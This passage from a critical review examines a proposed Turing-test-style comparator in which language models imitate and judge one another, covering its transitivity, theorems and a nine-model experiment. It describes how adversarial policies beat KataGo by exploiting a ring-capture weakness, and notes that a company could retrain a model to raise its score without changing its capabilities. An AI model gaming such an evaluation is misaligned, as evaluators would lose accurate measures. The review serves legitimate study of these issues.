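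The mathematical claim also became weaker, changing from layers that rank every agent to a partial order that holds only under certain conditions. The March post described agents in the same layer as unable to simulate one another, but its own definition makes such agents incomparable. Under that definition, two agents have equal rank when each can pass for the other.

One condition is that every agent must rank at least as high as itself. This might fail because an agent instructed to imitate itself may behave differently from one without instructions, for example by exaggerating its own habits, and its copy might then reject it. The paper assumes that the instructions make no substantial difference. The other condition is transitivity, which is much harder to guarantee.

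## Whether pairwise comparisons add up to a ranking

Transitivity can fail in contests much simpler than an imitation game. In matching pennies, two players simultaneously show a 0 or a 1. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both remember every earlier round, so a player that works out its opponent's rule can win from then on. *The IMP game* (2016) traces the repeated version to the philosopher Michael Scriven. The game requires no language or knowledge of the world, so it is a convenient first test of one machine against another.

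### A ladder of opponents

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Hibbard studied the game as a contest between computer programs. He proved that for any limit on computing time, some predictor eventually predicts every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader eventually evades every predictor that stays within it. The winning program simulates all its possible opponents, so it needs far more computing time than they have. Hibbard also ran small experiments in which the players recorded each other's habits in lookup tables. A player's table grew when the player won and shrank when the player lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the memory. More frequent random moves prevented this, because a player that tosses a fair coin wins half its rounds against any opponent.

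Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), turned the game into a scale. In the simpler of his two versions, each evader has a fixed number of internal states and a table that determines its next bit and next state from its current state and the bit it sees. Level m contains all evaders with at most m states. An agent's level is the highest m for which it eventually predicts every evader in level m without further mistakes.

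An agent can reach any chosen level by elimination. It lists all the evaders at that level, predicts whatever the first one on the list would do, and crosses off each evader whose behavior does not fit the game so far. Every wrong prediction removes at least one candidate, so the agent must eventually stop making mistakes. But the list grows quickly, from 4 possible rule tables for an evader with one state to 256 for two states and about 10^26 for ten. No agent with a finite number of states can reach every level, because a large enough evader can simulate the agent and do the opposite of what it predicts.

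Levels are numbers, so comparing them is transitive. They also reflect success against hard opponents, whereas Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives most of its weight to simple environments. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) revises the scale, basing it on how fast the running times of the defeated evaders grow. Some growth rates cannot be ranked against each other, because one function can be larger than another at even numbers and smaller at odd ones, so a classification by growth rate alone may leave some pairs unranked.

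### Machines in all three roles

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (2012), by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues including Hibbard, combines games like this with Turing's imitation game. In its general scheme, the judge, the subject to be imitated and the candidate under test can all be Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program.

They also worked out a game in which the judge sends a string of bits and the other two answer at the same time. The reference subject tries to match the judge's string, while the candidate tries to match the reference subject. The judge earns points when the reference subject predicts well and when the candidate fails to copy it. Both conditions matter because a judge rewarded only for good prediction would send trivial strings, and one rewarded only for failed copying might send random strings that leave the reference subject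 guessing. The judge knows which player is which, so it does not have to identify anyone.

Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a Turing Test between arbitrary interactive programs as an idea "that has never been considered before", and they do not cite the 2012 paper. The claim is too strong, because their generalized Turing test is essentially the 2012 scheme with copies of one agent as both judge and reference subject, and Chutchev had put programs in all three roles in 2010. They also write that nobody had asked whether Turing Tests are transitive. The 2012 paper raised the question for pairwise contests between machines, although its counterexample comes from matching pennies rather than an imitation game.

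The comparator itself seems to be new. Neither earlier paper singles out the case where the target judges its own imitator, uses the result to define "at least as intelligent", or looks for conditions that would make that relation transitive.

### Three machines that break the ranking

The counterexample has three simple machines. As predictors, they follow these rules:

- a₁ always shows 1.
- a₂ shows 0 first, and from then on repeats its opponent's first bit.
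- a₃ shows 0 first, and from then on shows the opposite of its opponent's first bit.

As evaders, they show the opposite of what their rule says. The table gives the first five bits of every pairing.

| Predictor | Evader | Predictor's bits | Evader's bits | Winner from the second bit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | 11111 | 10000 | a₂ |
| a₂ | a₁ | 00000 | 00000 | a₂ |
| a₁ | a₃ | 11111 | 11111 | a₁ |
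| a₃ | a₁ | 01111 | 00000 | a₁ |
| a₂ | a₃ | 01111 | 10000 | a₃ |
| a₃ | a₂ | 00000 | 11111 | a₂ |

So a₂ beats a₁ in both roles and a₁ beats a₃ in both roles, but a₂ only ties with a₃, because each wins as the evader. This means "beats" is not transitive. Neither is "does at least as well as", because a₃ ties with a₂ and a₂ beats a₁, yet a₃ loses to a₁.

Hibbard's scale avoids the contradiction by putting all three machines in the lowest class. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues thought this kind of scale could mislead. Suppose one agent always defeats opponents up to class 5 and another always defeats opponents up to class 500. A copy of the stronger agent is changed only so that it loses on purpose whenever it recognizes one particular opponent from class 0. The copy plays almost exactly as well as the original, but it drops to class 0 because it no longer defeats every opponent in any class.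 They remark that similar reasoning could put humans in class 0 too.

They concluded that average results are a better basis for a scale. But an average over infinitely many possible opponents needs weights, and if simple programs get most of the weight, the best scores go to agents that are good at beating simple programs. They sketched a procedure that starts from such weights, plays the programs against one another, gives more weight to the winners and repeats. This procedure seemed intractable to them, so they suggested ratings like those used in chess as a more practical substitute.

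### Go programs that lose to weak players

Some of the strongest game-playing programs have a weakness like this that nobody built in. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond to any position. It learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

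The adversary wins by getting KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It does not play Go well, and most amateurs can beat it. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the results form a cycle. Even with ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games against the adversary.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. That could still be true of players trained to play well against everyone. The circle appears because one of the three players was trained to beat a single opponent.

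Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 92% of its games. Another adversary won 56% against a KataGo network from May 2024 that used 65,536 search steps per move.
- The researchers alternated between training the adversary and training the defender for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games, though it did worse when the defender searched more.
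- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The ring attack still worked.

People easily handle variations on the attack, but the programs fail to transfer a defense from one variation to another. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore positions neither side would create.

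In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The conditions favored Shin, who received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points and had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). He protected his lead by keeping the game simple. The result helps indicate how large KataGo's advantage is, but it does not show that Shin is stronger on equal terms.

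The other reason is the old weakness. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an August report of a livestream, the Chinese champion Ke Jie says that people can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", with chaotic moves that slowly wear the program down. He says this can work even when the program gets a nine-stone head start, but calls it exploiting a bug rather than winning by real strength. His claim is plausible because Wang and colleagues had already found that human experts could copy their adversary's strategy without a computer's help.

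An imitation game could have the same problem. Someone might train an imitator against B until B accepted its replies, without giving it B's other abilities. The imitator would then rank at least as high as B. Mitropolsky and colleagues instructed their models to imitate but did not train them, so their experiment does not test for this.

### Why imitating an imitator is not enough

Mitropolsky and colleagues point out two gaps in a simple argument that imitation should be transitive even if winning at Go isn't. The argument is that if A can do everything B can do, and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C.

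A can pass for B, and B for C, even when A can't pass for C. One reason is that A has only shown that it can do what B asks for. Suppose B writes poems and plays chess, while C only plays chess. A writes poems just as B does but can't play chess. If B asks unknown agents only for poems, A passes for B. If C asks only for chess moves, B passes for C, but A fails.

The second gap is that the judge changes from B to C. Suppose B does ask for chess, and A replies with slightly weak moves. B can play as well as C but is worse at spotting other players' weak moves, so B accepts A where C would reject it.

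Statistical imitation closes both gaps because it doesn't depend on a judge. It requires one system's replies to differ only slightly from another's after every possible conversation, and these limits add up. If A's replies differ from B's by at most 0.02 and B's differ from C's by at most 0.03, then A's differ from C's by at most 0.05.

This result holds only if A is as good at imitating C directly as it is at imitating B imitating C, although Mitropolsky and colleagues say that no further assumptions are needed. Their proof treats A as a single source of messages, but A gets different instructions depending on whom it is imitating. Suppose A can imitate B perfectly and B can imitate C perfectly, but A refuses when anyone directly tells it to imitate C. Then both premises are true, but the conclusion is false.

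### Theorem 3 and its price

The paper's main theorem replaces most of this statistical imitation with assumptions about how B behaves as a judge. It starts with A ≥ B at tolerance α and B ≥ C at tolerance β, and concludes that A ≥ C at tolerance

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

The other three letters measure how well these assumptions hold:

- **ζ:** When B is the distinguisher, in at least a fraction ζ of its games it tells the unknown agent to imitate C. B then plays the rest of the game as though it were C trying to recognize another C.
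- **γ:** When B plays the distinguisher in C's manner, its behavior differs statistically from that of the real C by at most γ.
- **δ:** With probability at least 1 − δ, A does no worse when told directly to imitate C than when told to imitate B and then, as B, to imitate C.

The theorem also assumes that B is right at least half the time in the games where it does not ask for an imitation of C.

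The proof starts with a game that B can judge and replaces one participant at a time until it reaches the game that C must judge.

1. B's advantage against A is at most α over all its games. If B at least breaks even in its ordinary games, its advantage in the games where it asks for C can be at most α/ζ. In those games B is comparing A's imitation of C with B's own.
2. The real C replaces B as the judge. This adds at most γ.
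3. The real C replaces B's imitation of C as the thing A is compared with. B already passes for C at tolerance β, so this adds at most β.
4. A now receives the instruction to imitate C directly instead of by way of B. This adds at most δ.

In the remaining game, C tries to distinguish A's imitation from another C, which is the test for A ≥ C. Small differences between B's and C's messages can add up over a game, as in the earlier color example, so γ in step 2 has to cover the whole conversation.

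The requirements are strict. To guarantee ε = 0.1, it is enough to have ζ = 0.1, with β, γ and δ no more than 0.025 each and α no more than 0.0025. Then β, γ and δ add up to at most 0.075, and α/ζ adds at most 0.025. So B may be right at most 50.25% of the time when A imitates it. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 0.0025 could take about 20,000 games against B's own copy and another 20,000 against A. Even then, a measured advantage of exactly zero would be compatible with a true advantage of almost 0.005. Ruling out a true advantage above 0.0025 with 95% confidence could take about 80,000 games of each kind.

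The number of agents also matters, because B may need to ask for imitations of many of them. If B makes only one such request per game and divides its games evenly among 100 possible Cs, ζ is 0.01. Keeping α/ζ at 0.025 then requires α to be 0.00025. Estimating α with an equally small standard error could take two million games of each kind.

Even under ideal conditions, the tolerance in the theorem grows along a chain of comparisons. If ζ = 1 and γ and δ are zero, the formula becomes ε = α + β, so two links with a tolerance of 0.05 each guarantee only 0.10 for the whole chain. In a long row of agents, each might pass for the next even though the first could not pass for the last, just as neighboring shades on a paint chart can look the same while the ends look different. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a partial order with one fixed tolerance above zero.

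An earlier version of the theorem, in Mitropolsky's March post, let the distinguisher consult a fresh copy of itself during the game. It also required every agent in the group to sometimes ask for an imitation of each of the others. Mitropolsky acknowledged that the proof relied on what a competent agent could do and didn't show how often it would do it. The later version removes the consultation and includes the probabilities.

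It is still hard to see why a real agent would satisfy the assumptions. A language model trying to identify its own copy has little reason to ask for an imitation of a third model. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current models behave this way. In their experiment, just under 60% of the two-step chains were transitive at zero tolerance. An experimenter could instruct each model to make such requests in a tenth of its games, but the models would also have to judge like the agents they were imitating.

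### One judge for every pair

Transitivity is easier to prove if one fixed judge assesses every pair. The judge no longer changes between the two links, so B doesn't need to judge in C's manner. Suppose A passes for B in front of this judge at tolerance α, and B passes for C at tolerance β. Suppose also that, in at least a fraction ζ of its games about B, the judge uses the same procedure as in its games about C, including the request to imitate C. Then A passes for C in front of the same judge at tolerance

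ε = ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β.

If ζ = 0.99 and α and β are both 0.02, ε is about 0.045, only slightly more than α + β. But the first term grows quickly as ζ falls. It is about 0.056 at ζ = 0.9 and reaches 0.5 at ζ = 0.5, which is uninformative because no advantage can be larger than 0.5.

This term appears because the proof allows the judge to be wrong in every game where it uses a different procedure. If the judge is right at least half the time in those games, as Theorem 3 assumes of B, the same calculation gives only α/ζ + β. The proof also assumes, as before, that A imitates C equally well with or without the detour through B.

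A fixed judge therefore makes a ranking more likely to hold together, but the ranking still depends on the choice of judge.

### Turing Scores

Mitropolsky and colleagues also define three scores that do not require transitivity. They compare them to the Elo ratings of chess players, which researchers also use to rank AI models from people's votes. Let f(A,B) be the fraction of games in which B accepts A's imitation of it, and q(A) the fraction in which A accepts its own copy. The scores are averages over all the other agents, B, in a chosen set:

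- **Fooling score:** F(A) = the average of f(A,B).
- **Distinguishing score:** D(A) = ½q(A) + ½ × the average of 1 − f(B,A).
- **Turing Score:** T(A) = ½F(A) + ½D(A).

T(A) is the probability that A succeeds against a randomly drawn opponent when a coin toss decides whether A plays imitator or distinguisher.

Every agent gets a number, so any two can be compared. Averaging also limits the effect of a deliberate loss. In a set of 100 agents, deliberately failing against one opponent in both roles lowers T by less than 0.01, whereas on Hibbard's scale one such failure could move an agent from the top to the bottom.

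But the numbers depend on which other agents are in the set. In the earlier example, A is strictly above B at a tolerance of 0.05. B accepts its own copy in 80% of games and A in 74%, while A accepts its own copy in 90% and B in 30%. Suppose a third agent, either C or E, joins them. C accepts A in 20% of games and B in 90%, while A accepts C in 50% and B accepts C in 10%. E accepts A in 90% of games and B in 50%, while A accepts E in 10% and B accepts E in 40%.

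| Agents in the set | F(A) | D(A) | T(A) | F(B) | D(B) | T(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.645 |
| A, B and E | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.835 | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.508 |

B scores higher than A when the set includes C, but A is far ahead when E replaces C, even though A, B and their games against each other are unchanged.

The scores can also disagree with the comparator for a reason unrelated to the choice of set. If B accepts its own copy in 10% of games and A in 10%, B has no distinguishing advantage and A passes. But B contributes only 0.10 to A's fooling score, because that score measures how often B says "same" to A, regardless of how often B says it to its own copies. An agent that rarely recognizes itself will therefore lower the fooling scores of all the others.

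The choice of opponents can change which of the Go programs ranks first. Suppose a league contains the adversary, one copy of KataGo and nine amateurs. If the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time and loses to every amateur, while KataGo beats every amateur, KataGo wins about 90% of its games and the adversary about 10%. Now replace eight of the amateurs with more copies of KataGo, which win half their games against one another. The adversary now wins 87% of its games and comes first, while each copy of KataGo wins about 50%. Likewise, if a league of language models included many closely related models from one company, it would favor an imitator that had learned to fool those models.

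## What nine language models did when they imitated one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the generalized Turing test on nine language models, having each model imitate every other. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Mistral's Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B. All nine came from the same period and had been public for some time, so each model's training data could have included text by or about the others.

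Nine imitators and nine targets make 81 pairings, including nine in which a model faces its own copy. The May version of the paper had ten games per pairing. The revised version has 2,160 games, with 40 for each of the nine pairings among Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 25 for each of the other 72.

The imitator's instructions named the exact model it had to imitate, and the distinguisher had up to 40 turns to reach its verdict. The experimenters sent both sets of instructions as ordinary user messages, because companies handle hidden system messages differently, and left each model's reasoning effort and other settings at their defaults. The results therefore describe the models as an ordinary customer would use them, and a model set to reason longer might play differently.

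### Agreement with the leaderboards

The order of the nine models by Turing Score is close to their order on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The usual measure of such agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σr² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and r is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Here it is about 0.97. With nine models, two swaps between neighbors would give 0.967. Mitropolsky and colleagues also found broad agreement with LiveBench, another set of benchmarks, and with the Arena rankings, which come from people's votes.

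This correlation is striking for a test with no answer key, but a high correlation was fairly easy to get with these nine models. They range from an eight-billion-parameter model to some of the strongest public models of early 2026, and any measure that can tell large models from small ones will agree considerably with a leaderboard. Suppose a measure could only sort the nine into a top, middle and bottom three, and ordered the models within each group at random. Its correlation with the true order would average 0.90, and it would reach 0.967 or more about 9% of the time. The observed correlation is therefore good evidence that the scores separate tiers of models, but weak evidence that they can order models within a tier, where people most often want to know which model is more intelligent.

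In the May results, GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, with the highest fooling score, but it was poor at the distinguisher's job, so Gemini had the highest overall Turing Score.

### Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini at two tolerances

With a tolerance of zero, GPT-5.4 is strictly above Opus, because Opus accepted GPT-5.4's imitation at least as often as it accepted its own copies, while GPT-5.4 accepted Opus's imitation slightly less often than it accepted its own copies. With a tolerance of 0.1, each passes for the other, so they tie.

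At a tolerance of 0.1, the comparison is not transitive even among three leading models. Gemini passes for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 passes for Opus, but Gemini does not pass for Opus.

The game counts put bounds on the distinguishing advantages behind these verdicts. Opus caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games, so it accepted Gemini 45% of the time. Since d = ½(q − f), and d is above 0.1 for Gemini imitating Opus, Opus must have accepted its own copies more than 65% of the time. If it had accepted all of them, d would be 0.275. Opus also caught Qwen3 32B in 24 of 25 games, which puts Qwen's d above 0.30. When GPT-5.4 is the target, d cannot exceed ½ × 7/39, or about 0.09, even if GPT-5.4 never accepts the imitator, because it accepted its own copy in only 7 of 39 games.

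| Imitator | Target and distinguisher | Distinguishing advantage, d | Passes at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Opus | 0 or less | Yes |
| Opus | GPT-5.4 | above 0, at most 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemini | GPT-5.4 | at most 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemini | Opus | above 0.10, at most 0.275 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Opus | above 0.30, at most 0.48 | No |

With 40 games of each kind, the standard error of d can be as large as 0.056. Qwen's failure to pass for Opus is far too large to be explained by an error of that size. The result that GPT-5.4 is strictly above Opus is less certain, because it depends on the signs of two small measured advantages. If neither model could detect the other, each measured advantage would be positive about half the time, so about half of all repetitions of the experiment would still rank one model strictly above the other.

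When Mitropolsky and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, the ranking at zero tolerance reversed. GPT-5.4 had a d of 0.075 when imitating Opus, and Opus had a d of exactly 0 when imitating GPT-5.4, which puts Opus strictly above GPT-5.4. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two tie under either wording. The tie is the safer reading, though it depends a good deal on GPT-5.4's trouble with its own copies.

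At zero tolerance, just under 60% of two-step chains across all nine models were transitive. This share needs to be compared with a baseline, because some chains would be transitive by chance. If half of all pairings passed and the passes were scattered at random, half the chains would be transitive. Raising the tolerance doesn't steadily make the ranking more consistent, because every extra pass can create new chains that may not be transitive.

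### A model that disowns its copies

The 0.09 ceiling means that at a tolerance of 0.1, every possible agent passes for GPT-5.4. If passing were transitive and GPT-5.4 passed for Opus, every other agent would have to pass for Opus too, even Ministral 8B, which is absurd. Qwen passes for GPT-5.4 in this sense, and GPT-5.4 passes for Opus, but Opus recognized Qwen as an impostor almost every time.

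GPT-5.4 rejects nearly everybody, which also lowers the fooling scores of the other eight models but not its own, since it never judges itself. Suppose all nine imitated equally well, with the other distinguishers accepting 60% of imitations and GPT-5.4 accepting 18%. GPT-5.4's fooling score would be 0.60 and the others' about 0.55. Its lead in fooling is therefore partly due to its harsh judging. But that harshness also limits its distinguishing score to at most 0.59, even if it catches every impostor.

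*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5, failed to recognize its own writing. The researchers had ten language models each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then asked every model whether it had written each text. GPT-5 answered "no" to almost everything, remarking in its reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right in 10% to 11% of cases, where guessing would give 10%. They attributed at least 94% of the texts to GPT or Claude models.

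So a "different" verdict from GPT-5.4 may reflect caution about claiming an identity, and may be little evidence of whether it noticed anything. Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) proposed a "textual mirror test", in which an agent must work out whether it is talking to another agent, a mimic or itself. They considered self-recognition one component of general intelligence. They based the test on the mirror test for animals, which they say gorillas have failed because they treat eye contact as aggressive and avoid looking at the face in the mirror. GPT-5.4 could be failing for a similarly irrelevant reason. The imitation games can't settle this, but they give no sign that GPT-5.4 has a hidden ability to tell its copies from Opus, since its advantage against Opus was small under one wording and zero under the other.

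Models do better at the coarser task of identifying which model family their conversation partner belongs to. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that language models can often do this, and that they are best at recognizing their own family. This is the closest independent evidence about the distinguisher's task. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or detailed criticism of the nine-model experiment.

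### Interviews and longer conversations

In the version with querying, the imitator could interview a specimen of the target for up to 20 turns before the game. Some models did worse after the interview, even though they could have ignored what they had learned. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from pairings where the interview had made the imitation worse, and found that the imitator sometimes reduced the specimen to a checklist or a slogan and then played a caricature.

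Some pairings were also tested with a fixed number of interview questions, between one and eight. Gemini passed for Opus in every game once it had asked at least one question. Opus imitated Gemini best after five questions, but the exact position of that peak is unreliable because each setting had only about ten games, which gives a rate of 50% a standard error of 16 percentage points. Gemini's improvement after a single question is more believable.

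A model can pick up another's style without trying to imitate it. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied services that secretly swap one model for a cheaper one partway through a conversation. The model that takes over adopts the first model's style so closely that software trained to identify models by their writing can mistake it for the first. An interview helps an imitator in the same way, but less, because the specimen appears in it as the other speaker.

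The same effect can make an honest copy look like an impostor. Tian found that a long conversation shifts a model away from its usual style, and that some detection methods calibrated on fresh conversations then flagged genuine models up to 100% of the time. His remedy was to have the claimed model reply to the same conversation several times and compare the suspect reply with those. This wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest cases on two commercial models and caught 81% of the substitutes after four turns. The remedy resembles the variant in Mitropolsky's March post where the distinguisher may consult another copy of itself. In the basic game, the distinguisher has no such reference and must guess how its copy would sound ten messages into an unusual interrogation.

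Extra turns for the distinguisher had a clearer effect than extra interview questions. Opus caught Gemini's imitation in 40% of games after one turn and in 90% after three or more. Gemini caught Opus's imitation in 20% after one turn and in 70% to 80% after three to five. But Ministral 8B accepted Gemini's imitation nearly every time, no matter how many turns it had.

The distinguishers stopped well before they had to. The May version reports 5,332 distinguisher messages in 1,547 games, or about three and a half per game, although the cap was 40. Stopping early may be one reason why Opus caught Gemini in only 55% of the games in the main experiment, where it decided when to stop.

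Longer conversations may simply reveal more of a model's style. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a simple classifier used only the wording of an answer to identify the model that wrote it. It was right 59% of the time for answers from the second turn of a conversation and 85% of the time for answers from the fourth, but it identified Claude almost perfectly by the second turn. If Claude's style is that distinctive, Opus has an easier job as a distinguisher than a model that writes like several of its rivals, even if its questions are no harder.

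### Four judges, four orders

The experiment also included the universal version of the test, with Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen as the outside judges. These four plus GPT-5.4 served as imitators and targets. Each judge heard 20 combinations of imitator and target, ten times each, which makes 80 combinations and 800 games. (The paper gives the total as 80, which matches the number of combinations.)

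For each judge, Mitropolsky and colleagues scored each of the other four models on how often the judge accepted that model's imitations and how often the judge rejected other models' imitations of it. The table shows the average of the two. The last row, calculated from the published scores, is the share of all these imitations that the judge accepted.

| Model | Judge: Opus | Judge: DeepSeek | Judge: Gemini | Judge: Qwen |
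|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| Gemini | 0.646 | 0.517 | – | 0.556 |
| Opus | – | 0.565 | 0.517 | 0.432 |
| DeepSeek | 0.297 | – | 0.500 | 0.446 |
| Qwen | 0.287 | 0.452 | 0.483 | – |
| Imitations accepted | 43% | 90% | 1% | 77% |

Opus ranks first with two judges and last with a third. GPT-5.4 ranks first with Opus and Qwen as judges but third with DeepSeek. Only Opus, as a judge, gives the models widely spread scores, with the two strongest well above the other two. The scores have standard errors of up to 0.065, so much of the ordering from the other judges could be chance.

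Gemini's column is the extreme case because Gemini almost always answered "imitator", and a judge that always does so gives every model exactly 0.5. The scores of 0.517 and 0.483 come from a single game out of 120, in which Gemini accepted Opus's imitation of Qwen. If Gemini had rejected that one too, all four models would have tied.

According to the paper, however, Gemini as judge also produces a clear hierarchy under the Turing comparator, as Opus does. Both claims can be true because the comparator also counts how often the judge recognizes the real target. If Gemini rejects every imitation, its advantage is half the rate at which it recognizes the target, regardless of the imitator. Every model then passes for a target that Gemini seldom recognizes, but none does if Gemini usually recognizes the target. The resulting hierarchy ranks the models by how recognizable they are to Gemini and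 depends little on how well they imitate one another.

Opus worked better as a fixed judge. Its hierarchy held up to a tolerance of 0.3 and agreed with the one from the main experiment. DeepSeek and Qwen produced no hierarchy at any tolerance above zero. Mitropolsky and colleagues conclude that Opus is currently the best fixed judge, which is reasonable, although we trust its order partly because it puts the models known to be strong on top.

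### What the distinguishers asked about

For the May version, Mitropolsky and colleagues used fixed rules to sort 12,092 questions from the transcripts. Of these, 18.6% were about mathematics, science, coding or reasoning, while 41.8% probed the other agent's identity, style, formatting, policies or exact compliance with instructions, or asked it to talk about itself. Just over half the questions in the distinguishers' first messages included a probe of this second kind.

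The study notes that the models asked about technical subjects more often than human judges do. Technical subjects made up 18.6% of the models' questions. Jones and Bergen's figure for human judges, 12%, is a share of games rather than questions, but the models averaged nearly eight questions a game, so they asked one or two technical questions in a typical game.

In the published transcripts, Gemini, playing Grok, joked about taxes and the number 42. Gemini also played Opus. When Opus asked whether it was exaggerating its "Claude-ness", Gemini admitted it had played "the tragic AI" earlier. Opus said such well-judged answers almost made it more suspicious, but then accepted Gemini as another Opus.

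In another game the roles were reversed, and Gemini asked Opus outright whether it was an Anthropic model instructed to pose as Gemini. Opus said it would not go on denying it, and wrote a haiku that ended with "Claude beneath the veil". The game counts as a failed imitation. It is some evidence of how long Opus will keep up a lie under direct questioning, but it doesn't measure which of the two models can solve harder problems.

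To test how much the results depended on such cues, Mitropolsky and colleagues then told the distinguishers to ignore identity and surface style and ask substantive questions. The table shows how often Opus detected each of two models imitating it.

| Imitator of Opus | Ordinary instructions | Style and identity ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 (96%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 (55%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

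These drops are much too large to be due to chance. Even if Opus accepted all its own copies under the new instructions, its advantage would be at most 0.14 against Qwen, down from more than 0.30, and at most 0.02 against Gemini. Gemini would now pass for Opus at a tolerance of 0.1, so the chain from Gemini to GPT-5.4 to Opus would no longer be broken if its other two links still held.

The paper describes the relationships between models as stable under changes of instruction, apart from some shifts in particular models. The change was large for Opus, the best distinguisher of the group. Opus can surely think of problems that it can solve and Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, can't. Yet in 18 of 25 games, Opus either didn't set such a problem or didn't count a wrong answer as evidence against the other player. The new instructions may also have made Opus more reluctant to answer "different"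 without firm proof, in which case it would have accepted more players in general. Either way, its near-perfect record against Qwen had depended on cues it was no longer allowed to use.

For now, the Turing Scores are therefore best read as a measure of how well a model imitates another model's style and detects such imitations. Among these nine models, the scores correlate with benchmark results. That correlation might not hold for other models, because a company could change a model's score without changing its capabilities by retraining it to write more blandly or to reveal its identity whenever asked.

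Mitropolsky and colleagues expect this to improve. They argue that distinguishers will have to turn to harder questions as imitators get better at copying surface behavior, and that none of these models had practiced the game. But when the restricted instructions forced Opus to turn to harder questions, it caught fewer impostors than before.

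## Whether successful imitation shows greater intelligence

Suppose that thousands of games had settled beyond doubt that A passes for B and B doesn't pass for A. It would still be an open question whether A is more intelligent. Neither Mitropolsky's blog post nor the later paper sets out the argument for this step by step, but their remarks fit together as four premises:

1. If B cannot tell A's imitation from another B, then A has produced what B would have produced under B's questioning.
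2. B's questions can reach everything B can do.
3. Producing B's behavior takes at least B's intelligence.
4. If B fails to imitate A, then B lacks some ability that A has.

The first three support the claim that A is at least as intelligent as B. The fourth supports the word "strictly", provided the missing ability is part of intelligence.

### Premise 1: A produced what B would have produced

Mitropolsky argues that observation is our only evidence, so if no observer can tell two situations apart "by any means whatsoever", they are the same situation. He compares this to general relativity, where a passenger in a closed container cannot determine by any experiment whether it is accelerating or standing in a gravitational field. But the physics requires that every possible experiment fail to distinguish the two cases, whereas A passes for B when one observer fails to tell them apart using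 the questions it happened to ask.

A judge may fail to tell an AI from a human because their answers don't differ or because the judge misses the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations using short written answers about characters who lie, joke or misunderstand each other. More than 3,800 people each saw one human answer and one AI answer and had to pick out either the human one or the AI one. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, so there were clear differences to find. People mostly missed them, scoring 0.77 when looking for the AI answer and 0.27 when looking for the human one, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5, judging the same kind of pairs, scored about 2 on both tasks.

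A judge can also tell human and machine answers apart but mistake which is which. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the human answer, it chose GPT-4's answer far more often than chance because it assumed longer answers were human. The comparator keeps the minus sign when a judge does worse than chance, so a judge like this counts as fooled.

The tolerance also allows A to pass despite some differences that B detects. At a tolerance of 0.1, A still passes if B accepts its own copies every time but accepts A only 80% of the time.

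Mitropolsky makes a more careful claim than premise 1, writing that A can do everything B can do, "at least from B's perspective". On that reading, A has only produced replies that B would accept as its own. When answers are easy to check, this is nearly as good as showing that A can do what B can. If B asks for the factors of a large number, it can multiply them to check A's answer. But if B asks for a legal opinion and can't tell a sound one from one that is merely fluent, its acceptance proves much less.

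### Premise 2: B's questions can reach everything B can do

B can ask for anything it can do itself and follow up on a suspicious answer. Mitropolsky adds that publicity, which spoils most benchmarks, should improve this test because models trained on discussions of the test would learn to ask better questions.

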